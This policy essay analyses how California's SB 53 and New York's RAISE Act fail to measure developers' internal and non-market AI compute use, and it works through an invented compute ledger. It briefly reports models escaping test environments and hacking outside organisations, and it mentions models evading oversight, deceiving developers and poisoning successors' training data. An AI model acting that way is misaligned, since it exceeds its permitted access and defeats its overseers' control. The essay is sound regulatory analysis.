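# Transparency rules and the measurement of internal and non-market AI use

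## Which AI use escapes customers, and what measuring it would require

Transparency rules for frontier AI are laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to publish or file information about those models and their risks. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces many of the gaps in these laws to an assumption inherited from product regulation, that a company first develops a product and then puts it on the market, which is when its duties begin.

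A good deal of AI use happens outside the public market. Developers run their own models to write code and to help build the next model. Governments run models in settings closed to the public, and anyone with the hardware can run a model whose parameters are free to download. Outsiders do not know how much computing this use takes, and the new transparency laws may not let them find out.

### The argument from customers

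One reason to want the figure is the argument that customers abandon products that fail them, so a company that wants to keep its revenue has to make AI that behaves predictably. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, writing that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, reportedly the most cautious company, leads the field, while Cruise was due to shut down and Uber had to sell its unit. They think the link between safety and success is causal. It probably is, though Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator took away its licence.

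In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) introduced, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that safety had until recently been good for sales, because most of the company's revenue comes from businesses and businesses avoid risk. She added that Anthropic had held back a new class of model because of its potential for cyber warfare, and that customers wanted it anyway. In that case, commercial pressure favoured an earlier release.

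The argument holds only if the buyer notices the failure and traces it to the product, and the seller loses money over it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), take the basic reasoning from the economics of product safety. They note that it can fail because companies may misjudge how safe their own products are, and because some harms fall on people who never bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that buyers will reject systems that visibly misbehave, so the dangerous ones will be those that behave well enough to be attractive.

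So the argument is partial even where customers exist, and its first step is missing where they do not. Kwon and Casper list sources of information about a product on sale that exist whether or not its maker wants to disclose anything: user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors. None of these exist for a model that runs only inside a company.

When an AI developer's own coding agent breaks things, its engineers complain and the company pays for the wasted hours, so it has a reason to fix the agent. This pressure doesn't extend to faults that engineers miss or costs that fall on people outside the company. Developers also often run "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request, because researchers find them more useful than the restricted versions sold to customers.

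The reassurance offered by the market argument therefore depends on the share of AI computing that serves paying customers. If nearly all of it did, the argument would at least apply to nearly all AI computing, whatever its weaknesses. If half did, confidence about the other half would need a different basis. This share measures how much computing the argument covers, but by itself it is a poor measure of danger, since one hour that an agent spends editing training code may matter more than a thousand hours of customer chat.

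### What counts as non-market use

Non-market use is AI use that is not subject to ordinary customer feedback. It consists of developers' internal use of their own models, government use, and the use of privately run open-weight models.

Internal use means a developer running its own models for its own work, but researchers disagree about what counts. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately departs from this and focuses on the task. Under its definition, a model is internally deployed when it does "privileged" work, such as AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, running evaluations or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can buy access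 to the same model. This wider definition better suits a question about customers, because a developer may use a model it also sells to write the training code for that model's successor, and customers don't see that use.

Government use is hard to classify because governments are paying customers that can complain and cancel contracts. But some government use is secret, so other buyers cannot learn from public complaints when a system fails. The people harmed by a mistake are also often not the buyer. A person whose benefit claim a system wrongly rejects did not choose the system and cannot switch to another. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, citing its classified capabilities and unique dynamics. The case for exclusion is weaker for a town hall that uses a chatbot to draft letters, because it behaves much like any business client. Counting all government hours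 as non-market use therefore overstates the non-market total somewhat, so it is better to report them on a separate line.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. People who run one privately do judge it, and may well delete it, but the developer receives no payment from them, loses no revenue when they stop using it, and need never learn that anything went wrong. A company that hosts such a model and sells access to it has ordinary customers, so only private running falls outside the market.

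### Units of computing work

Measuring any of this requires a common unit, usually compute, the computing work that AI chips do. Compute has two broad uses, training and inference. In training, the chips process data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters. In inference, they run the finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a user's question. The two overlap. In reinforcement learning, a kind of training, the model attempts many tasks and the developer strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so much of the compute goes to producing output. Developers also have models write text or code, known as synthetic data, to train other models.

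A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Lawmakers use FLOP counts to decide which models a law covers, and California and New York set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations in training. An accelerator-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. A chip's speed is needed to convert between the two units. Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip, performs at most 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. That is about 7 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations would take roughly 14 million H100-hours at peak speed. Real training runs need more because they run below peak speed.

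A raw count of chip-hours gives slow and fast chips equal weight, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts them into H100-equivalents. For example, a Google TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 in the same time, so an hour on one counts as about 2.3 H100-hours.

### The share, and one developer's ledger

The quantity of interest is a fraction:

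non-market share = non-market compute ÷ all compute

Calculating the internal share of a developer's use requires both its internal hours and its total hours. Fifteen million internal hours a month is 15% of the total if the developer uses 100 million hours, and 75% if it uses 20 million. Growth in internal hours doesn't show whether the share is rising. If internal use doubles from 15 to 30 million hours while the total triples from 100 to 300 million, the share falls from 15% to 10%. Epoch can estimate the size of a developer's fleet from outside, but it can't tell from that estimate how much of the fleet the developer uses internally.

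An invented developer makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose it uses 100 million accelerator-hours a month, all on H100s.

| Use | Million accelerator-hours a month |
|---|---|
| Serving ordinary customers | 45 |
| Serving governments | 10 |
| Work of its own staff and AI agents | 15 |
| Reinforcement-learning runs and synthetic data | 20 |
| Other training | 10 |
| Total | 100 |

This is about 137,000 chips running day and night. At $1.95 per chip-hour, Epoch AI's central estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, they would cost about $2.3 billion a year, close to the $2.5 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2024. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, nearly thirteen times the invented fleet. The rows are simplified, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how their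 compute divides among similar purposes, and rates the measure as relatively straightforward to collect.

This developer's non-market share is 15%, 25% or 45% depending on which uses are counted, though its activity is the same in each case. Counting only the work of its staff and agents gives 15%. Adding the government hours gives 25%, and adding reinforcement learning and synthetic data as well gives 45%.

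It is hard to decide whether to count the 20 million hours in the fourth row. Customers eventually try the model that comes out of this training and may leave if it is bad, which is a reason not to count them. But much of the work is a model producing output that no customer will ever read, and Charnock and colleagues list generating training data among their privileged tasks. They also note that a misaligned or compromised model could poison the data used to train its successor. The case for counting synthetic data seems stronger than the case for counting reinforcement learning, but we can't count only one if the ledger merges them. The last 10 million hours are training in the plainer sense, so they belong in the denominator but not the numerator.

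Other definitions also change the result. If customers can also buy the models behind 10 of the 15 million staff-and-agent hours, only the other 5 million pass the "exclusively internal" test, and the narrowest share drops from 15% to 5%. Leaving all training out of the total, so that it covers only inference for customers, governments and staff, instead raises that share from 15% to 21%. The result also depends on whose compute is counted, because cloud companies use their own chips to sell access to developers' models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models is up to roughly a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding 25 million such hours to the invented ledger, all for ordinary customers, lowers the 45% to 36%.

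No row in the table covers private use of open-weight models, because it runs on other people's machines. Calculating a share that included this use would require a worldwide compute total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, or 12 million if chips take two quarters rather than one to go into service. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of that. Even perfect records from all five would leave out most of the world's compute and all private use of open-weight models.

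### Five questions for a reporting rule

A rule could lead to extensive documentation of internal use without providing this fraction. The answers to five questions show how close a rule comes to providing it.

1. Who reports? The duty may fall on the developer, on the cloud company that rents out the chips, or on the user. The regulator also has to know who is covered, and Kwon and Casper describe a circle here: the facts that would bring a company under a law, such as its training compute and its uses of a model, are facts that the regulator often cannot demand until it has established that the company is covered.

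2. What triggers the report? It may be a release, a date or a change in the model. California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a report tied to deployment would never fall due for a model that stays inside the company. A fixed date has its own weakness, since a company may assess a system in January and then retrain and reconnect it daily throughout February. Charnock and colleagues would require a report at every significant change, and at least every 90 days.

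3. Which figures does it contain? A summary of risks can be thorough and include no quantity of compute at all. Even a quantity may be the wrong one. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose what proportion of their internal inference runs on internally deployed models. If the invented developer ran 12 of its 15 million staff-and-agent hours on such models, it would report 80%, and no reader could work back from that to 15%. The fraction needs both terms, in the same unit and for the same month, with the rows named.

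4. Who receives it? A public figure that showed compute moving to internal work could push competitors to speed up their own, so Charnock and colleagues would publish high-level or normalised figures and send the details to regulators or trusted third parties. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. An aggregate would be enough to judge how far the market argument reaches overall. It would also hide a single developer whose share was far above the rest.

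5. Who checks it? Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may find a report hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record can count against them later. That works best for claims that a later accident could contradict, and a wrong compute share would rarely cause one. Outsiders can test the total to some degree. Epoch AI reached 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI from its disclosed electrical power and 1.64 million from its reported cloud spending, which is good agreement for two rough methods. Neither method shows how many of those chips were working for customers.

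## California's SB 53: the quarterly summary on internal use

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a strict frontier AI bill, in 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed a much narrower successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. This is the closest California law comes to requiring a report on internal use, but developers can comply without giving any quantities.

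The Act applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. Most of the duties that touch internal use fall only on large frontier developers, whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Between them, developers must produce four kinds of document.

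| Document | Who owes it | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Standing document, reviewed every year | The public |
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
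| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Staff with a specific need to know |

### What "deploy" leaves out

A developer must publish a transparency report, where one would expect to read about a powerful new model, only when it deploys the model. The Act defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A developer can therefore have its whole engineering staff use a finished model, and give an outside testing firm access to it, without publishing a report.

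Suppose a developer finishes a large model in January, uses it for eight months to write training code and generate data, and in September releases a smaller model trained partly on the large one's output. The report due in September covers the smaller model. The larger model needs no report unless someone outside the developer can use it.

The Act doesn't define "third party", so it's unclear whether a developer's sister company counts as one. It does define "affiliate", a company under common control, but uses the word only in the revenue test. If a sister company isn't a third party, a conglomerate could run an unreleased model through all of its businesses without deploying it in the Act's sense.

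Even for a deployed model, developers disclose little about use. Every frontier developer gives the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any general restrictions, and contact information. Large frontier developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. None of this covers how much the developer itself uses the model.

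### "Extensively internally"

The Act addresses internal use more directly through the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer publishes its procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The developer must describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Finally, it must describe how it protects the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models from insiders and outsiders.

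The legislature left "extensively" undefined. Kwon and Casper note that the threshold could depend on how long or how heavily a developer uses a model, how closely it is tied into other systems, or how far staff rely on its output. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions. The hypothetical developer in the previous section used 15 million accelerator-hours a month on the work of its staff and agents. If most of that went to summarising meetings, the use would be extensive by volume but not by the other measures. A single agent with permission to launch training runs might use 50,000 hours a month, or 0.05% of the developer's compute, and matter much more.

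In practice, each developer sets its own threshold. The law only requires it to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. The state can fine a developer that doesn't comply with its own framework, which gives developers a reason to word their frameworks loosely. For example, a promise to review any internal model used for more than a million hours a month would be easier to enforce than a promise to review "significant" internal use, because the company could dispute what counts as significant.

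Publication helps somewhat. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, so outsiders can see whether it has loosened its test for extensive use. But they can compare only procedures, and a framework could fully satisfy the Act without showing whether the developer runs one model internally or twenty.

The framework and the summary also cover only catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading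 the control of its developer or user. The definition covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, so it includes internal use, but it excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

California's rules for internal use cover only harm on a scale that most unreliable software never approaches. They would not normally apply to a coding agent that corrupts experiments every week, so they do little to replace the pressure customers would apply if the agent were sold.

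### What the summary need not contain

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its own use of its frontier models. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to the Office in writing.

The word "any" leaves some doubt about whether the developer must assess internal-use risk every quarter and report the result, or must only submit a summary of whatever assessments it has made. The second reading seems closer to the text. It wouldn't let a developer avoid assessments indefinitely, because the developer must describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, and must follow that framework. But the developer also decides in the framework how often to do the assessments.

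The schedule is similarly loose. The Act does not say what makes an alternative schedule reasonable or require the Office to approve one. A developer could propose to report twice a year, or only when it brings a new model into internal use. The Attorney General could argue in court that such a schedule was unreasonable, but until then the developer's choice would stand.

The statute does not list what the summary must contain. The developer need not state how many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) its models processed for internal purposes, how many accelerator-hours this took, how many AI agents it ran, which models it used, or how it divided its compute among training, experiments, internal use and customers. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the office's public page on the reporting portal, repeats the clause without specifying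 any contents.

Suppose that a year later the invented developer has cut back service to customers and set its agents to designing the next model, so that its staff and agents use 45 million hours a month instead of 15 million while the total is unchanged. If its assessors conclude both times that the existing safeguards are adequate, the two summaries could be word for word the same, and the Office would have no way of noticing that the internal share had tripled.

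Some summaries probably contain figures. The chance that a model evades oversight depends on how many copies are running, what they have permission to do, and how much of their activity anyone checks, so a competent assessor would have to consider scale. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer that described heavy internal use as limited might break that rule, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But a developer that says nothing about scale has not obviously misled anyone. Since the Act sets no unit, one company might count tokens and another the number of employees with access, in which case the Office couldn't add their figures.

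### Training compute as a yes-or-no test

The Act's only compute figure is the threshold of 10^26 operations, which determines whether a model is a frontier model. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so some internal compute is counted as reinforcement learning. The Act does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data for the next model.

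A developer near the threshold has to do this arithmetic at least roughly, but the Act doesn't require it to disclose the result in its transparency report or framework, or to announce that it has crossed the threshold. Without the figure, the state can't distinguish a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations from one trained with fifty times as many. New York, by contrast, requires large developers to register.

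Compute used to run a model never counts towards the threshold. A developer could train a model with just under 10^26 operations, use a hundred times that much compute running it on its own research, and have no obligations under SB 53. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but left the matter to future legislation.

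Under the revenue test, a company that trained a frontier model only for its own research and sold nothing might not count as a large frontier developer, because it might have no revenue. It would then owe neither a framework nor a summary on internal use. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the clause on civil penalties names only large frontier developers. Who must report on non-market use therefore depends partly on sales in the market. Few companies with less than $500 million of group revenue can pay for a training run of that size, but one with patient investors could.

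The Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update these definitions. The legislature told it to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. Training compute is hard for outsiders to verify when they have never seen the model. The Department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to enact them.

### Incident reports and the July 2026 hacks

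When a developer reports a critical safety incident, the Office's reporting mechanism must record whether the incident was "associated with internal use of a frontier model". This yes-or-no answer is the only information about internal use that the Act guarantees a regulator will receive in a fixed form. Counting the yeses over several years would show how many serious incidents began inside companies, but it wouldn't give a rate, because the Office doesn't know how much internal use there was.

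There may be few incident reports to count, because a critical safety incident has to be one of four things: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the committee's analysis, legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm.

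In the summer of 2026 OpenAI admitted that one of its models had escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and into three outside organisations. These failures happened while the models were at work inside their developers, which is the situation the internal-use provisions seem designed for. But SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called the narrower law a mistake. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes an unsupervised cyberattack, but only at the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

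The framework and the summary were more likely to catch the problem, because a developer must assess the risk that a model evades its control even if no one has been hurt. The public cannot check whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's summaries mentioned that risk, because the Act keeps them confidential.

### After a developer files

The Office must let only personnel with a specific need to know see reports on internal use, and must protect the reports from unauthorised access. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can request state documents.

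Legislators added this secrecy late in the bill's passage. The committee's analysis, written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes they had made to meet opponents' concerns. One replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries. Another dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The legislature's stated reason for confidentiality is that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold an account of how an agent got past a monitoring system, but a much weaker one for withholding a yearly total for the whole industry, which the Act doesn't provide for either.

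From 1 January 2027, the Office must write an annual report for the legislature and the governor, with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The report does not cover internal-use summaries, so lawmakers will not learn from it even how many developers complied with the duty to submit them.

A separate clause allows the Office and the Attorney General to share certain documents with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Kwon and Casper take it to cover reports generally, but it lists only incident reports and reports from whistleblowing employees, not the summaries. The clause doesn't prohibit sharing the summaries, and the Office might find authority to do so elsewhere in state law. But an official who wanted to send a worrying summary to a federal agency couldn't rely on this clause to get past the need-to-know rule.

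The Office "shall review" the incident reports it gets from developers, but the Act does not require it to do anything with the summaries. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes the law's design as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks and empowering government to verify their claims. For internal use, California has so far legislated mainly the first part of that design. Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in the Act, and the Office receives a company's summary without the underlying evaluation data.

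Whistleblowers might fill part of the gap. The Act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation. This clause would not protect an employee who only thought the public should know how much compute went to internal agents. It would not protect contractors either, because legislators removed them from the bill.

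The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Earlier drafts set the maximum at $10 million. A large frontier developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the clause covers, the maximum is 0.2% of that revenue. The invented developer, paying $1.95 per chip-hour, would spend $1 million on computing in under four hours. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, which probably worries these companies more than the fine.

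It would be difficult to prove that a summary doesn't comply, though, because the law doesn't say what a summary must contain. A violation would be easy to prove if a developer filed nothing, but a developer that filed two bland paragraphs each quarter might be safe.

The redaction rule applies to documents that a developer publishes, so it does not cover the confidential quarterly summary. A developer may redact a framework or transparency report as needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer that put compute figures in its framework could presumably redact them as trade secrets. It can leave such figures out of the quarterly summary, because it writes the summary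 itself.

### Attempts to strengthen the law in 2026

The summer's hacks led OpenAI to ask the legislature to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It meant incidents in which a model could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise confidential information. Developers would learn more about their own internal use, but the parts of OpenAI's post that Engadget quoted did not propose a way to measure the amount of that use.

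In September Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires audits of SB 53's summaries. That month he also ordered state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53 by 16 November. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked how to require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of their frameworks, and how to expand the incidents that must be reported to include loss of control.

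The resulting report came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the report's main proposals: baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent oversight, and powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the experts would cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. In the same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, seeking to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

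All of this still needs legislation. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). In early December, Newsom was planning an executive order that would let agencies start implementing the new rules before the legislature passed them, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026).

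CalMatters also lists a recommendation to require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. This would be much closer to a measure of internal use than anything in SB 53, but the figure would depend on how "automating AI development" was defined. For the invented developer, it might be 15 million hours a month if the term covered only the work of staff and agents, and 35 million if it also covered reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Agents that handle the company's legal work or accounts would presumably not count. Calculating a share from either figure would also require the developer's monthly total.

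## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315: registration, rule-making and audits

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of it copies SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds the frameworks and transparency reports identical. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act doesn't prescribe what the internal-use risk summary must contain.

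Hochul had signed an earlier bill in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators that they would amend it. The amending bill, S. 8828, became chapter 96 of the year's laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The New York State Senate has posted the bill in full. Its Assembly companion, A. 9449, posted by the New York State Legislature, has the same drafting number and provisions.

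The amendment removed some provisions that would have helped to measure AI use. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes the December bill as covering developers that spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models and made those models available to New Yorkers. They would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and show state officials their unredacted safety protocols. At $1.95 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 51 million chip-hours, so any company near the threshold would have had to add up its training compute. The amended Act uses a revenue threshold instead, as California's does. A lab that trained very large models and gave them away could have fallen under the December bill, but might not have to produce a framework or summary under the amended Act.

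The remaining differences from California mostly concern what the state can do.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Large frontier developers, renewed at least every two years |
| Filing summaries less often than quarterly | The developer sets a reasonable schedule and informs the state | The developer asks, and the office must agree |
| Passing summaries to other government bodies | The sharing clause doesn't list them | The office may do so |
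| New reporting duties | Mostly need new legislation | The office may make rules |
| Annual report | Critical safety incidents, from 2027 | Incidents and anything else relevant to model safety, from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower protection | Some employees | None in the Act |

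### Which internal models fall under New York law

The Act covers a frontier model only if at least some of its development, deployment or operation happens in New York, so it can cover models that are not for sale. If engineers in a Manhattan office use an unreleased model that runs on servers in Texas, for example, the model is arguably operating partly in New York. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the Act more narrowly, as covering developers who make their models available in New York.

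If only a company's San Francisco staff built and use a model, that model is probably outside the RAISE Act, even if the company sells a different model throughout New York. A developer could therefore keep a research model out of its New York summaries by denying its New York staff access to it. Few would bother while the summaries need to contain so little, but a duty to report figures would give developers more reason to do so.

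The Act also exempts academic AI research at accredited New York colleges and universities, and Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing to research institutions in the state.

### What registration reveals

Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The developer files the statement with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

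The codified text, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), requires the statement to identify the developer and its trading names, its principal address and New York offices, its owners, and three contacts. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one must name only holders of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially.

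DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, so anyone will be able to see which companies accept that they are large frontier developers. California has no such list. But the section doesn't require the statement to name any models, so a company that sells one chatbot and uses a dozen unreleased models could file the same information as a company with only the chatbot.

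After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information. That comes to $365,000 a year, and the hypothetical developer from earlier spends that much on computing in under an hour and a half. The Attorney General might also seek the larger penalties in the table, because the Act requires developers to transmit the statement. The clause on daily fines applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, so a company could argue that the clause doesn't cover it. The state may act against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

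### Companies that the office doesn't know about

The list depends on companies identifying themselves. Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and EU laws and found that internal systems can escape oversight in three ways: definitions leave their coverage unclear, assessments capture a changing system at one moment, and regulators know much less than developers do. Unclear coverage and missing information make each other worse, which creates the circular problem mentioned earlier.

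When a model stays inside a company, the regulator has to show that the law covers the company before it can demand answers. In New York that means showing that the company trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, that its group had enough revenue, and that the model has some connection to the state. The revenue may be in published accounts, but the training compute is in the company's own records, which the Act gives DIGIT no power to demand from a company that hasn't registered. DIGIT therefore can't get the compute figure without first showing that the company is covered, which requires that figure.

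Outside estimates of a company's chips don't solve this. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an H100's peak speed is about half the low-precision figure given earlier. If training runs at 40% of that peak, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which the hypothetical developer's 137,000 chips could finish in about three weeks. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the company spent those weeks training a frontier model or answering customers.

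The problem is mild for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models are so well known that a failure to register would be news, but much worse for a company that never releases a model. A New York trading firm with billions in revenue might train a general-purpose frontier model for its own analysts. It would have to register, publish a framework and file summaries, but if it did none of these, probably no one outside the firm would notice. An employee could report it, but the Act has no whistleblower protections. The Attorney General can investigate businesses under other state laws, but would first need a reason to look at this firm.

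DIGIT can't easily fix this by making a rule, because only large frontier developers have to register. It can ask registered companies for more information, but it has no clear power to make every company with a big computing cluster declare whether it has trained a frontier model. A law could do that by tying the duty to something visible, such as the cluster.

DIGIT faces a smaller version of the same difficulty after a company registers, because it can't ask about a particular unreleased model without knowing that the model exists. But by then it already has authority over the company and can ask it a general question.

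### The portal and the quarterly deadlines

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that, under the department's guidance, the summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. The first full quarter under the Act ends on 31 March 2027, so the first summaries would be due by the end of April.

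Neither account mentions any request for chip-hours, tokens or the number of models in internal use. National Law Review advises companies to write down their computing assumptions, but in an internal memorandum on whether the Act applies to the company.

Fixed calendar quarters still matter for measurement because developers' summaries in New York will cover the same three months unless the office agrees otherwise, whereas summaries in California might cover different months. If New York's office ever required figures in the summaries, it could compare developers and total their figures without adjusting for dates.

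DIGIT is also small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that it made its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September, with more staff to follow. The state had budgeted $10.4 million to put the Act into effect, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, and hadn't said how large the office would become. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review safety frameworks. National Law Review notes that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

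Large developers pay the office's costs in "pro rata shares", but the Act doesn't specify the basis for dividing them. If the department divided the costs by compute, it would need each developer's total compute, which is the denominator of the non-market share. It seems more likely to divide them by revenue or equally.

### Sharing the summaries

DIGIT must consider sending internal-use summaries to the Attorney General and may share them with "other governmental entities," which aren't limited to New York bodies. Developers will probably file nearly the same summary in New York and California, so a federal agency could get a worrying summary from New York even if California officials hesitated to share it.

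The Act exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law, along with summaries of internal-use risk filed "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". But developers file those summaries under section 1422, and section 1421 covers the published documents. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court would probably read the exemption as covering the summaries, especially since the office must restrict access to them anyway. Summaries that the office passes to another government body have a separate exemption, which doesn't contain the apparent mistake.

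The exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements, so a developer that put sensitive figures in one would have to rely on the general protection for trade secrets.

### Powers that could reach compute

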